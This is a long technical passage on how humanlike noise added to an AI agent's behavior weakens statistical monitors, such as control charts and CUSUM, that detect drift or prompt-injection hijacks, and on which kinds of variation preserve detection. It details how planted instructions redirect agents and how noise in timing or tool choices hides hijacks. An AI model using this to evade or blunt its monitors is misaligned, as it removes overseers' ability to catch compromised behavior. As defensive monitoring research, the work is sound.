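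The 10-second standard deviation in the shop example was invented. As a rough check, GPT-5.2's score for resource use on the airline tasks corresponds to an average standard deviation of about 26% of the mean, across measures such as time and cost. For a refund that takes 60 seconds, that would be about 16 seconds, so the random pause would widen the spread by about half instead of doubling it.

An agent's wording varies a lot, unlike a steady response time. Fewer than one reply in 20 repeats exactly, so a monitor that looked for exact matches would already be useless, and rotating a dozen greetings would make it hardly any worse.

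Variability harms detection most when it is added to something that never varied before. If the agent checks the parcel before every normal refund, a refund without a check is strong evidence of a hijack. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sessions are hijacked and all of them skip the check. An alarm on every skipped check would then catch all 100 with no false alarms. If the designer made the agent skip the check in 2% of normal sessions, as a busy human clerk might, the same alarm would produce 198 false alarms, and only about a third of all alarms would be genuine.

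## What does added noise do to control charts and CUSUM?

Factory engineers have long had a problem like the shop's random pause, because a gauge adds random error to every part it measures. They can calculate how many more observations a wider spread adds before an alarm, or how many more misses it causes.

Suppose a corrupted memory makes the shop's agent look up every order twice, so the average refund takes 70 seconds instead of 60. The standard deviation is still 10 seconds. Before the drift, one refund in six took longer than 70 seconds, so the shop can't detect the change from a single refund. It wants to detect the change after as few refunds as possible.

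### Shewhart's chart

The oldest tool for this is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces the field of change detection back to it. The shop plots each refund time in order and draws limits three standard deviations above and below the mean, at 90 and 30 seconds. Any point outside the limits raises an alarm.

If refund times follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, a normal refund has a 0.27% chance of falling outside the limits. The average run length with no change present is the inverse of that probability, or about 370 refunds between false alarms. NIST's statistics handbook calls the customary standard of about two in a thousand arbitrary and says the choice depends on how much risk the managers will accept.

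After the drift, the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new mean, and about 2.28% of refunds cross it. The chart therefore takes about 44 refunds (1/0.0228) on average to raise an alarm.

Detection takes this long because the chart compares each refund to the limit separately. Ten refunds in a row at 75 seconds would be strong evidence that something had changed, but none would come near the limit.

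### Adding up small deviations

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule that adds the evidence up. His CUSUM (cumulative sum) starts from the log-likelihood ratio of each observation x,

ℓ(x) = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

where f₀ is the probability density of x under normal behavior and f₁ is its density after the change. The ratio is positive when x is more typical of changed behavior and negative when it is more typical of normal behavior. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The monitor keeps a running total,

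S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ(x_t)), starting from S₀ = 0

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

For two bell curves with the same variance σ² and with means μ and μ + d, the ratio simplifies to

ℓ(x) = (d / σ²) × (x − μ − d/2)

With the shop's numbers this is (x − 65) / 10. A refund of 65 seconds is halfway between the two means and adds nothing. Each second above that adds 0.1 nats, and each second below it subtracts 0.1. A threshold of about 4.1 nats keeps false alarms 370 refunds apart on average. Here are ten invented refunds, with the drift starting at the fifth:

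| Refund | Time (seconds) | Log-likelihood ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 71 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 49 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 63 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 74 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 66 | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 81 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 61 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 77 | +1.2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 75 | +1.0 | 4.4 (alarm) |

CUSUM raises an alarm at the sixth refund after the drift began. The slowest of the ten refunds took 81 seconds, so the control chart would have raised no alarm.

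CUSUM needs the reset at zero because normal refunds would otherwise delay detection. Each contributes −0.5 nats on average, so after 100 normal refunds a sum without the reset would be about −50, and it would take another 100 refunds after drift began to bring it back to zero. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* describes the rule as a test that restarts whenever the evidence for normal behavior reaches a new high.

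Many textbooks write the same rule without logarithms. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (Lau and Gandy, 2012) uses S_t = max(S_{t−1} + x_t − d/2, 0) for observations with a normal mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The amount subtracted each time, d/2, is called the reference value and tunes the chart to a shift of size d. Bourazas (2026) warns in *Statistical Process Control* that a chart tuned to small shifts reacts slowly to large ones, and vice versa.

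### The shortest possible delay

A rule that raised an alarm at every refund would detect drift immediately, so speed alone is a poor measure of a monitor. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed comparing only rules whose average run length to a false alarm is at least some chosen number γ. Among those, the best rule has the shortest average detection delay in the worst case, considering every possible time of the change and everything that could have happened before it. Lorden needed a worst case because, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, no single rule has the shortest delay for every time of change.

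Lorden showed that when γ is large, the shortest possible worst-case delay is approximately

log γ / D

and that CUSUM achieves it. Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one observation gives for the change once the change has happened:

D = ∫ f₁(x) log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) dx

In 1986 George Moustakides proved the stronger result that a CUSUM whose threshold gives an average run length of exactly γ is the best rule by Lorden's criterion, whether γ is large or small.

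The formula follows from the average log-likelihood ratio, which, according to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), is negative before the change and equal to D after it. The running total therefore rises by about D per observation after the change and reaches a threshold h in about h/D observations.

CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any test accumulates h nats. If nothing has changed, each test has a probability of at most e^(−h) of ever reaching h. Lorden proved that if this probability is at most 1/γ, false alarms from all the tests together are at least γ observations apart on average. Setting e^(−h) equal to 1/γ gives the threshold h = log γ. Lorden also proved, with a much harder argument, that no other rule could do better.

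Because the threshold grows with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Doubling γ adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the threshold. In the shop's case D is 0.5, so the shop could halve its false alarms by waiting about 1.4 refunds longer.

Lorden's formula holds for a change of fixed size. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies changes that shrink as γ grows, for which the formula may not hold.

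### The cost of noise at a fixed run length

For a shift of d between two bell curves, D is d²/(2σ²). If the natural variance is s² and a designer adds independent noise with variance v, the two variances add up, so

D = d² / (2(s² + v))

Added noise makes each observation weaker evidence of a shift, so detection takes longer. If the noise raises the variance from s² to s² + v, it multiplies the detection delay by (s² + v)/s² to first order, whatever the size of the shift.

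In units of 10 seconds, the drift and the natural standard deviation both equal 1. Adding noise with variance v = 1 doubles the total variance, and v = 3 quadruples it, which doubles the standard deviation. The shop's pause of up to 60 seconds has v = 3, because its variance is 300 square seconds and the natural variance is 100. The figures below assume that the added noise is bell-shaped, although the pause isn't. They also assume that the shop updates its baseline mean to include the average pause and resets every threshold to keep false alarms 370 refunds apart on average.

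| Added variance v | D (nats per refund) | Delay, three-sigma chart | Delay, CUSUM, log γ / D | Delay, CUSUM, Siegmund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 44 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 91 | 24 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 155 | 47 | 24 |

The control chart looks worse than it should here because it tests for both faster and slower refunds, while the CUSUM tests only for slower ones. A chart with only an upper limit would take about 27, 53 and 89 refunds to signal, which is still more than three times as many as the CUSUM in every row.

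The last column uses an approximation that David Siegmund published in 1985. It allows for the fact that the total usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. For bell curves, it has two steps. First find the number y that satisfies

γ = (e^y − y − 1) / D

and then compute

delay = (e^(−y) + y − 1) / D

Here y is the threshold in nats plus a correction of 1.166 × d/σ for the overshoot. The approximation works best for fairly small shifts, but it is accurate enough for this example. Lau and Gandy computed an average run length of about 930 for a CUSUM with a threshold of 5 and a shift of one standard deviation, and Siegmund's formula gives 938.

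The first-order formula suggests a simple rule: double the spread and you quadruple the delay. Siegmund's figures grow less than that, from 8.5 to 24, or 2.8 times. When each refund carries less evidence, false alarms also take longer to build up, so the shop can lower its threshold from 4.1 nats to 3.4 without getting more of them. The simple rule becomes more accurate as false alarms become rarer, but only slowly:

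| Average run length γ | Delay, v = 0 | Delay, v = 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 8.5 | 24 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 49 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 86 | 3.5 |

The length of the delay depends on how many refunds the shop handles. With 100 refunds spread evenly over each day and one false alarm every 100 days, the pause would move the alarm from about four hours after the drift to about 12. A shop with two refunds a day and a run length of 370 would wait 12 days instead of four, while its agent kept making the same mistake.

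If the natural standard deviation were 16 seconds, roughly the figure for GPT-5.2, the pause would multiply the first-order delay by 2.2 instead of four. If it were 60 seconds, the pause would add only 8% to the delay, but the monitor would already be slow because a 10-second drift would be a sixth of a standard deviation.

### The same cost in factory charts

Research on faulty gauges gives similar results with a different kind of chart. Maravelakis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2004), in *EWMA Chart and Measurement Error*, studied a chart that plots a weighted average of past observations, with more weight on recent ones. They calculated how long the chart would take to detect a shift when the gauge added random error, keeping the average run length at 370 throughout.

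For a shift of one natural standard deviation, the delay was 10.3 observations with a perfect gauge and 20.3 when the gauge's error had the same variance as the parts (v = 1). For a shift half that size, the delay also nearly doubled, from 41 to 79, as the formula for D predicts. For a shift of three standard deviations, it rose only from 2.2 to 3.2. A monitor always needs at least one observation, so the delay has less room to grow in proportion when the shift is very large.

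*Measurement error effect on the CUSUM control chart* (Maravelakis, 2012) later concluded that measurement error also greatly affects the CUSUM chart.

Factories can reduce gauge error by measuring each part several times. When Maravelakis and colleagues assumed five measurements of each part instead of one, most of the gauge's error averaged out and the delay fell from 20.3 to 12.2. The shop can't do this, because each refund has only one pause and measuring it again would give the same duration.

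### Noise in the data and noise in the total

Privacy researchers also add random noise deliberately, to hide what any one person's record contributed to an alarm. They have tried adding it at two points in the calculation, and one weakens detection a good deal more than the other.

*Locally private online change point detection* (2021) analyzes noise in the data themselves. Its privacy parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The guaranteed detection delay is proportional to 1/α², so halving α quadruples it. The formula for D behaves similarly when the added noise is much larger than the natural variation, because doubling the spread of the noise then roughly quadruples the total variance.

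Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, added noise to the CUSUM total rather than to the data. They drew fresh noise each time they compared the total with the threshold, and they also added noise once to the threshold. If the noise was small enough, the first-order delay was log γ / D, the same as without noise. In simulations with 10,000 repetitions per setting, delays at the mildest privacy levels were close to those of an ordinary CUSUM. Stronger privacy slowed detection, and nobody knows whether a better rule could avoid that.

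Noise in a refund time stays in the running total until the next reset, so its variance adds up from one refund to the next, whereas noise on a reading of the total affects only that reading. Humanlike pauses add noise to the refund times themselves, so they impair detection more than noise on the readings would.

### If nobody resets the limits

Suppose the designer adds noise with v = 1, and the shop corrects its baseline mean but keeps the control limits three natural standard deviations from the mean. The limits are now only 2.1 of the new standard deviations away, so 3.4% of normal refunds cross one of them, and false alarms come about every 30 refunds instead of every 370.

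Real drift raises an alarm after about 12 refunds instead of 44. The CUSUM behaves similarly if its threshold is unchanged. By Siegmund's approximation, its false alarms come every 55 refunds, and it detects the drift after 7.7 refunds instead of 8.5. An operator who measured only detection speed would conclude that the noise had helped.

That conclusion wouldn't hold for long in practice. At 100 refunds a day, the control chart would go from one false alarm every four days to more than three a day, and someone would have to look into each one. Sooner or later the shop would widen the limits. Widening them enough to restore the old rate of false alarms would raise the detection delay to 91 refunds, twice what it was before the noise.

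When the false-alarm rate is held fixed, added variation delays detection or causes misses. Otherwise, some or all of the harm is extra false alarms, which waste reviews. A test that reports a noisy agent's detection rate without the false-alarm rate can't show whether the noise did any harm.

### When there is only one session

Added noise delays the alarm for drift but doesn't prevent it, because the monitor keeps collecting evidence. For a hijack, the monitor usually has evidence from only one session, so noise makes it miss more hijacks.

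In the first shop example, hijacked refunds were three natural standard deviations faster than normal ones on average. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the threshold must lie 2.33 standard deviations from the normal mean. The false-negative rate is then

Φ( 2.33 − d / √(s² + v) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-shaped variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. With 100 hijacked sessions among 10,000, the expected results are:

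| Added variance v | Separation in total standard deviations | Hijacks missed | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 25% | 43% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 58% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 80% | 17% |

Even added noise no larger than the natural variation more than doubles the number of missed hijackings. At v = 3, averaging four hijacked sessions would restore the original separation from normal sessions, but the attacker may need only one session.

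More extreme hijacks are easier to catch, but the added noise stops mattering only when the hijack is very extreme. If the hijack differed from normal behavior by six natural standard deviations, the monitor would miss about 0.01% of cases without added noise and 25% with v = 3. At ten standard deviations, it would miss only 0.4% with the same noise.

### Assumptions behind the figures

All these calculations assume that the normal distribution of refund times is known, but the shop has to estimate it from past sessions. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) finds that manufacturers often treat such estimates as exact when making decisions. Charts with estimated limits can then have quite different run lengths than their designers intended.

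Small errors in the estimated standard deviation matter because false alarms come from the tails of the distribution. With 50 sessions, a typical error is about 10%. If the estimate is 10% too low, the three-sigma chart gives a false alarm every 144 refunds instead of every 370. If it is 10% too high, false alarms come every 1,034 refunds, but the chart detects drift more slowly than planned. Added noise also makes the baseline mean harder to estimate. At v = 3, the shop needs four times as many normal sessions to estimate the mean with the same precision in seconds.

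The shop knows even less about behavior after a change. Suppose it tunes its CUSUM to a slowdown of 10 seconds, but the real slowdown is 5 seconds. With no added noise and a run length of 370, Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of 28 refunds, slightly more than the 24 for a correctly tuned CUSUM. If the real slowdown is 2.5 seconds, the delay is 82 refunds instead of 57.

*Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) points out that CUSUM's optimality results apply to the exact log-likelihood ratio, and that a monitor that approximates the ratio can take longer to detect a change. The results therefore don't cover a badly tuned CUSUM.

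For data richer than refund times, the densities may be impossible to compute. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes models whose exact densities take too long to compute even with a handful of variables. It also cites an experiment in which the likelihoods a model had learned from images couldn't distinguish one collection of images from another. Nobody can write down the exact density of a support agent's emails either. A monitor has to reduce each email to a number first, and D then depends on how well that number separates normal emails from changed ones.

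Standard control charts and CUSUMs also assume that measurements are independent, which is often untrue for agents. A busy server can slow down several sessions in a row, and one mistaken memory can affect many customers. If the correlation between refund times is 0.5 for neighboring refunds and halves with each further step, the sum of a long series has three times the variance it would have if the times were independent. A CUSUM designed for independent times would raise false alarms for drift during many of these slow stretches.

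Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a 1998 result by Lai that extends the lower limit on the delay to some kinds of dependent observations, with D replaced by the long-run average evidence per observation. To use it, the shop would need a model of how its sessions depend on one another.

Added noise can be dependent too. If the designer gave the agent an occasional slow day instead of a new random pause for each refund, all of that day's refunds would take longer. Averaging their times wouldn't remove the shift, and a CUSUM could easily raise an alarm before the day was over.

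The noise may also depend on the quantity the monitor measures. Maravelakis and colleagues considered a gauge whose error grew with the average size of the parts. At the slowest rate of growth they tried, detecting a shift of one standard deviation took 103 observations instead of 10. That figure depends on the average size they assumed, but making pauses more erratic for longer tasks would risk a similar problem.

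Assuming a bell shape, by contrast, overstates the harm done by the shop's pause. The real pause never exceeds 60 seconds, so it produces fewer extreme values than bell-shaped noise with the same variance, and the shop can set a tighter threshold for the same false-positive rate. With the real pause, the monitor misses 69% of the hijacks from the first example, not 80%.

The pause also hides the 10-second drift less well than bell-shaped noise of the same variance would. Computing D from the pause's actual distribution gives about 0.15 nats per refund instead of 0.125, so the first-order delay is 39 refunds instead of 47. For small shifts, noise of a given variance hides a change best when it makes the total variation bell-shaped. A monitor gets the shorter delay only if it uses the correct distribution.

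Distributions with heavier tails create the opposite problem for a control chart, which is too many false alarms. Under a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a bell curve, 1.4% of normal observations fall more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the three-sigma chart would give a false alarm about every 70 refunds. The shop could avoid assuming any shape by setting its limits from the refund times it has recorded. It would need a lot of them, because only two or three normal refunds in 1,000 should fall outside the limits, which is too few to place the limits precisely.

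## Which kinds of variation weaken detection, and which do not?

The shop's random pause weakens a monitor that measures refund times but not one that counts parcel checks. A theorem called the data-processing inequality applies to both cases. If the same independent noise affects an agent's behavior before and after a change, the noise cannot make the change easier to detect.

### The data-processing inequality

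Let f₀ and f₁ be the distributions of behavior before and after the change, and let m₀ and m₁ be the same distributions once the noise has acted on them. Then

D(m₁ ‖ m₀) ≤ D(f₁ ‖ f₀)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence per observation. A short argument shows why. Imagine a monitor that did better with noisy refund times than any monitor could with the original ones. Anyone who had the original times could add the same noise with a random-number generator and run that monitor on the result. They would then be doing better with the original times than anyone can, which is a contradiction.

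*Sequential Change Detection with Local Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sets a limit for every possible detector. The shortest achievable delay depends on D, so noise in the data can lengthen it but not shorten it.

How much evidence noise destroys depends on how often it turns one kind of behavior into another. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) shows that when noise flips a yes-or-no observation with probability δ, at most (1 − 2δ)² of the evidence survives. Suppose the monitor records whether the agent looks up the order before the parcel. If the designer makes the agent reverse its choice in 10% of sessions, at most 64% of the evidence in that feature survives, and detecting a drift in it takes, to first order, at least 56% longer. If the agent reverses its choice half the time,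 the feature provides no evidence.

The loss can also be zero. Polyanskiy and Wu describe a criterion, due to Ahlswede and Gács, that amounts to sorting the possible behaviors into two groups. If the noise can never make a behavior from one group look like one from the other, no evidence about which group a session belongs to is lost. Rotating a dozen greetings can't make an email to the customer look like an email to a stranger, but skipping the parcel check in 2% of normal sessions makes those sessions look hijacked.

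### Noise that never reaches the monitor

The inequality applies to the data the monitor receives, so a designer can avoid weakening detection by adding the variation after that data is recorded. The shop's agent could issue the refund as soon as it is ready, and the log could store the time of the refund. The chat window could then wait up to 60 seconds before showing the confirmation. The customer would see the same humanlike pause, but the monitor would miss 25% of the hijacks in the first example instead of 69%. Similarly, a separate program could vary the wording of a reply after the log has stored the original.

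Even a pause inside the agent's run affects only some of the times in the trace. A pause before the first tool call lengthens the whole session but not the interval between the parcel check and the refund. A monitor with a timestamp for every step can use that interval instead of the session's total time.

Moving the variation has side effects. A customer who waits a minute may write "Hello?", which starts another turn and puts some of the variation back into the trace. Rewording replies after logging them also means the log no longer shows what customers received. A monitor that reads only the log won't detect it if the rewording program makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates the program.

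### Delays leave the evidence in tool calls

Suppose an attacker has planted a false instruction in the agent's memory. In half of its sessions, the agent now emails someone the shop has never contacted before. A normal agent does so in 0.1% of sessions. For a yes-or-no event with probability p after the change and q before it, the evidence per session is

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

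With p = 0.5 and q = 0.001, this is about 2.8 nats. If the designer makes the agent more sociable, so that it contacts someone new in 5% of normal sessions, the evidence falls to about 0.8 nats, because a new recipient is then only 10 times as likely in a hijacked session as in a normal one, down from 500 times.

The figure of 0.8 nats applies if hijacked sessions still include a new recipient half the time. If the agent adds its random contacts to those sessions too, the share with a new recipient rises to about 52%, and 0.9 nats remain.

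A random pause has no effect on the recipients. To compare the two kinds of variation, suppose the planted instruction also slows refunds by 10 seconds, like the drift in the earlier example. When two features vary independently, the evidence from each adds up:

| | Evidence from timing (nats) | Evidence from recipients (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added variation | 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Random pause of up to 60 seconds | 0.15 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
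| New recipient in 5% of normal sessions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The pause removes most of the timing evidence but only 11% of the total evidence. The extra contacts remove more than half of the total.

In practice, tool calls and timing aren't quite independent, because sending another email takes time. The total evidence is then the evidence from the tool calls plus whatever the timing adds given those calls. As long as the pause doesn't change what the agent does, it can reduce only what the timing adds.

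The difference is just as large when the shop has to judge sessions one at a time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are hijacked and the monitor raises an alarm for every new recipient. It catches 50 hijacks with or without the extra contacts, but the extra contacts raise false alarms from about 10 to 495. To keep false alarms to 1% of normal sessions, the shop could then follow up only one new recipient in five, and would catch 10 hijacks instead of 50.

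Tests on recorded sessions suggest that much of the evidence of a hijack is in the content that passes through the tools. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared two kinds of monitor on sessions that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One used only metadata (the tools' names, a short numerical code for the arguments and the length of each response). The other used the text of the arguments and responses. On tasks that the monitors hadn't seen in training, the metadata monitor had an AUROC of 0.64 and the text monitor had one of 0.89.

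If this holds generally, varying the arguments is riskier than varying the choice of tools. But the test favored the content-based monitor. Most of the attacks replaced arguments and falsified responses, so the content was bound to differ. All the attacks also targeted a single model, while the normal sessions came from eight models, so the monitor may have partly learned to recognize that one model's habits.

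*DriftNet* (2026) also detects hijacks from a log of the agent's steps, without access to the model's internals. It scored 0.983 on F1, which combines precision with the share of hijacks caught. In 98.7% of attacked sessions, it identified exactly where the planted text had entered. A pause before each reply would not change the tool calls, arguments or results in such a log.

### Detectors that add everything up

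Even when the evidence survives, a badly designed monitor can lose it. Consider a monitor that adds two numbers for each session, the refund time and the refund amount. It measures each as a number of natural standard deviations above the mean. A hijack raises the amount by three standard deviations and leaves the time alone. The shop keeps false alarms at 1%, and both features follow bell curves:

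| What the monitor uses | Hijacks missed, no added noise | Hijacks missed, timing noise with v = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund amount only | 25% | 25% |
| Sum of amount and time | 58% | 84% |

Even without added noise, the sum does worse than the amount alone because it includes the natural variation in refund times. Adding timing noise makes it worse still, although the amounts contain as much evidence as before. The monitor could drop back to 58% by dividing each feature by its current standard deviation, but it would have to ignore refund times to get back to 25%.

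Log-likelihood ratios do this weighting automatically. A feature with the same distribution before and after the hijack adds zero to the total whatever its value, so its noise has no effect. The shop can calculate these ratios only if it knows how the hijack changes each feature. A monitor can learn which features to ignore from labeled attacks, but not from normal sessions alone. In Zavrak's main test, standard tree-based classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.975 using features pooled over all of a session's tool calls.

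A compromise is to run a separate CUSUM on each feature and add up the totals. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, analyze a version of this method for cases where nobody knows which data streams will change. Their limit on the detection delay depends on the combined evidence from the streams that change. The unaffected streams still make detection harder, because their CUSUMs sometimes rise above zero by chance and the sum includes these rises.

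To allow for them, the shop needs a higher threshold. With one feature and a threshold of 9.2 nats, the total has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being above the threshold at any given time if nothing has changed. With ten independent features, the same guarantee requires a threshold of about 26 nats. If the hijack affects only one of the ten, that feature has to supply most of the difference. Monitoring more features therefore lets the shop detect more kinds of hijack, but it takes longer to detect each one.

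### When the hijack removes the noise

The data-processing inequality assumes that the noise stays the same after the change. If hijacked behavior lacks the added variation, its absence is a signal. The variation could disappear if the agent's instructions tell it to vary its replies and the attacker's text displaces those instructions, or if the attacker uses stolen credentials to issue refunds without going through the designer's software. If the software around the agent inserts the pauses, they will probably continue after a hijack.

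Losing the variation gives only weak evidence when the mean stays the same. For bell curves whose variance falls from σ² to rσ², the evidence per observation is

D = ½(r − 1 − log r)

When the variance halves, each observation provides about 0.1 nats of evidence on average, the same as when the mean shifts by 0.44 standard deviations. The evidence is weak because normal behavior also produces many values near the mean. Even a value exactly at the mean adds only 0.35 nats. If false alarms occur every 370 observations on average, detecting the change takes about 61 observations, to a first-order approximation.

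The signal is nearly useless in a single observation. The best possible test with a 1% false-positive rate raises an alarm when the value is extremely close to the mean, and it catches 1.4% of hijacks, compared with 1% for alarms raised at random.

An ordinary control chart does worse than that. When the variance halves, fewer points fall outside the three-sigma limits, so the average time between alarms rises from 370 observations to about 45,000. To detect the change, the shop would need a chart that tracks the spread or a CUSUM tuned to a lower variance.

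The more noise is added, the easier its loss is to detect. If the added noise had three times the natural variance, losing it would give 0.32 nats of evidence per observation. An increase in variance is also a little easier to detect than a decrease, since doubling the variance gives 0.15 nats per observation, compared with 0.1 for halving it.

A missing pause is much easier to notice, because it lowers the mean as well as the variance. In the first shop example, after the designer added the pause, the monitor raised an alarm for refunds faster than about 48 seconds. If a hijacked agent skipped both the parcel check and the pause, its refunds would take 30 seconds on average, and the monitor would miss only about 3% of them, compared with 25% before the designer added the pause. The shop can't count on this, though, because an attacker who knows about the pause can keep or imitate it.

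### Results from privacy research

Privacy research gives some idea of how much it matters where noise is added. In local differential privacy, each person randomizes their own data before sending it. The privacy parameter α limits what each report can reveal by requiring that no report be more than e^α times as likely under one true value as under another. A common method for yes-or-no data is to flip each answer with probability 1/(e^α + 1).

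This is the same kind of flipping as in the lookup example, so (1 − 2δ)² again limits how much evidence survives:

| α | Chance of a flipped answer | Evidence left, at most | First-order delay, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 58% | 1.7 times as long |
| 1 | 27% | 21% | 4.7 times as long |
| 0.5 | 38% | 6% | 17 times as long |
| 0.25 | 44% | 1.5% | 65 times as long |

For small α, the fraction left is about α²/4, so the delay grows as 1/α². Yadav, Cadir and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection*, found the same dependence in the related problem of working out from a complete record when a change happened.

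As described earlier, *Locally private online change point detection* reports a detection delay that grows as 1/α² when α is at most 1. For a shift in the mean, the simplest case, the guaranteed delay is proportional to σ² + 4/α², where σ² reflects the natural variation. This has the same form as s² + v in the shop's calculation. The paper also proves that no other locally private method can do much better.

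Noise weakens detection even more when the change affects only some kinds of cases. Say that drift affects only refunds for furniture, which make up 1% of all refunds. Without noise, the shop could ignore the other 99%. The method that the paper analyzes also has to hide which kind of case each report came from, so every report adds noise to every category, including furniture. The noise from irrelevant cases then obscures the relevant ones, much as the timing noise did in the summed monitor.

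Zhang, Liu and colleagues show that the form of the noise matters too. Their method classifies each observation as more typical of normal or changed behavior, then adds noise to that label. For a shift of one standard deviation, the size of the shop's drift, it keeps at least 0.045 nats of the original 0.5 at α = 1, so the first-order detection delay is at most 11 times as long.

In simulations, this method was consistently faster than one that cut off extreme values and added noise to the rest, with false alarms about equally rare. The second method was probably slower partly because its detector used the likelihood ratio for the original data, as the researchers had no simple formula for the noisy data. A monitor of a humanlike agent would have the same problem if it kept using a baseline from before the designer added the variation.

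Other privacy methods give the monitor the original data and add noise inside the detector. Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018) developed the first of these in *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection*, for uses such as detecting disease outbreaks from hospital visits. Their method adds noise to the log-likelihood totals. Their upper limit on the error in estimating when a change happened is the larger of two terms, one that doesn't depend on the privacy parameter ε and one proportional to 1/ε. Once the privacy requirement is weak enough that the first term is larger, relaxing the requirement further doesn't lower the limit.

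Xie and Zhang's result for CUSUM has a similar threshold. The first-order delay is unchanged if ε is at least 2Δ, where Δ is the most that changing one observation can change the log-likelihood ratio. Below 2Δ, their limit on the delay grows by a factor of 2Δ/ε.

Noise in the data reduces D, so it lengthens the delay by the same factor no matter how rare the shop makes false alarms. Noise inside the detector doesn't change D and affects only the step where the detector compares the total with the threshold.

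Noise added to the CUSUM total can cause a false alarm by pushing a low total over the threshold h. One draw of Xie and Zhang's noise exceeds h with probability ½e^(−hε/2Δ), while the total without noise exceeds h before any change with probability at most e^(−h). If ε is at least 2Δ, the first probability shrinks at least as fast as the second when the threshold rises, so a threshold of about log γ is still enough to guarantee an average run length of γ. If ε is smaller, large noise draws become the main cause of false alarms, and the same guarantee requires a higher threshold. With weak privacy (large ε), the extra delay grows at most with the square root of the threshold, so it becomes a smaller share of the total delay as the threshold is raised to make false alarms rarer.

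A humanlike pause that reaches the trace adds noise to the data, but the large factors in the table are not forecasts for agents. Privacy noise has to hide each individual answer, so at α = 1 it flips more than a quarter of them. An agent can seem natural with far less variation than that, and the designer can avoid varying the most informative features, such as recipients and refund amounts.

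## How well do detectors spot hijacked agents against varied normal behavior?

According to the calculations so far, random pauses should hide few hijacks from a monitor that reads tool calls, and random actions should hide many more. Nobody seems to have tested this by adding humanlike variation to an agent and counting the extra hijacks a monitor misses. The nearest evidence comes from tests in which normal sessions varied for other reasons. In those tests, many detectors already raised so many false alarms that they could tolerate little more variation.

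### The missing experiment

The experiment would need an agent like the shop's, connected to simulated tools so that a successful hijack does no harm. Researchers would run it on the same tasks with and without planted instructions. They would then repeat the runs, adding one kind of variation at a time, such as random pauses, reworded replies or extra lookups.

A test of how variability affects detection should keep everything else the same. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows one way to do this with simulated security logs. The simulator draws added events from a separate stream of random numbers, so switching on an option adds new events without changing the existing ones. Researchers could add random pauses to recorded agent traces in the same way. Changes to wording or actions would need new runs, because the agent reads its own earlier output before choosing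 the next step.

For each kind of variation, the researchers would fit the monitor's baseline to normal sessions that include it. They would then set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on a second set of normal sessions and count the missed hijacks. The second set has to be large because, with 1,000 sessions, only about ten lie beyond the threshold, and the actual false-positive rate would typically be off by about a third. With 10,000, the typical error falls to a tenth. About 330 hijacked sessions per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 25% to 35%.

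The normal sessions should include some that resemble hijacks, such as a refund issued without a parcel check because the courier lost the parcel. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* notes that false alarms in production are rarely random and come from legitimate work that looks like an attack. The researchers would also have to record whether each attack worked, because variation might change how often the agent obeys planted text, which would change both the number of hijacks and the share that the monitor misses.

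A monitor that ignores timing would be a useful control. If its results differed between runs with and without random pauses, something other than the pauses must also have differed.

### When hijacks are rare

Abbasi and colleagues ran the most thorough test of existing detectors. They first audited eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis and DriftNet. In test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. No evaluation varied that share, and six reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source.

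They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, the collection of synthetic traces that the banking hijack came from, and on recorded runs from AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and some of the content they read contains planted instructions. The recordings came from five models and included 2,294 hijacked and 392 normal traces.

The detectors used different parts of the trace:

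- The behavior detector used ten general features of the trace, such as the number of calls and the length of the results.
- The tool-count detector used the same features and also counted how often the agent called each tool.
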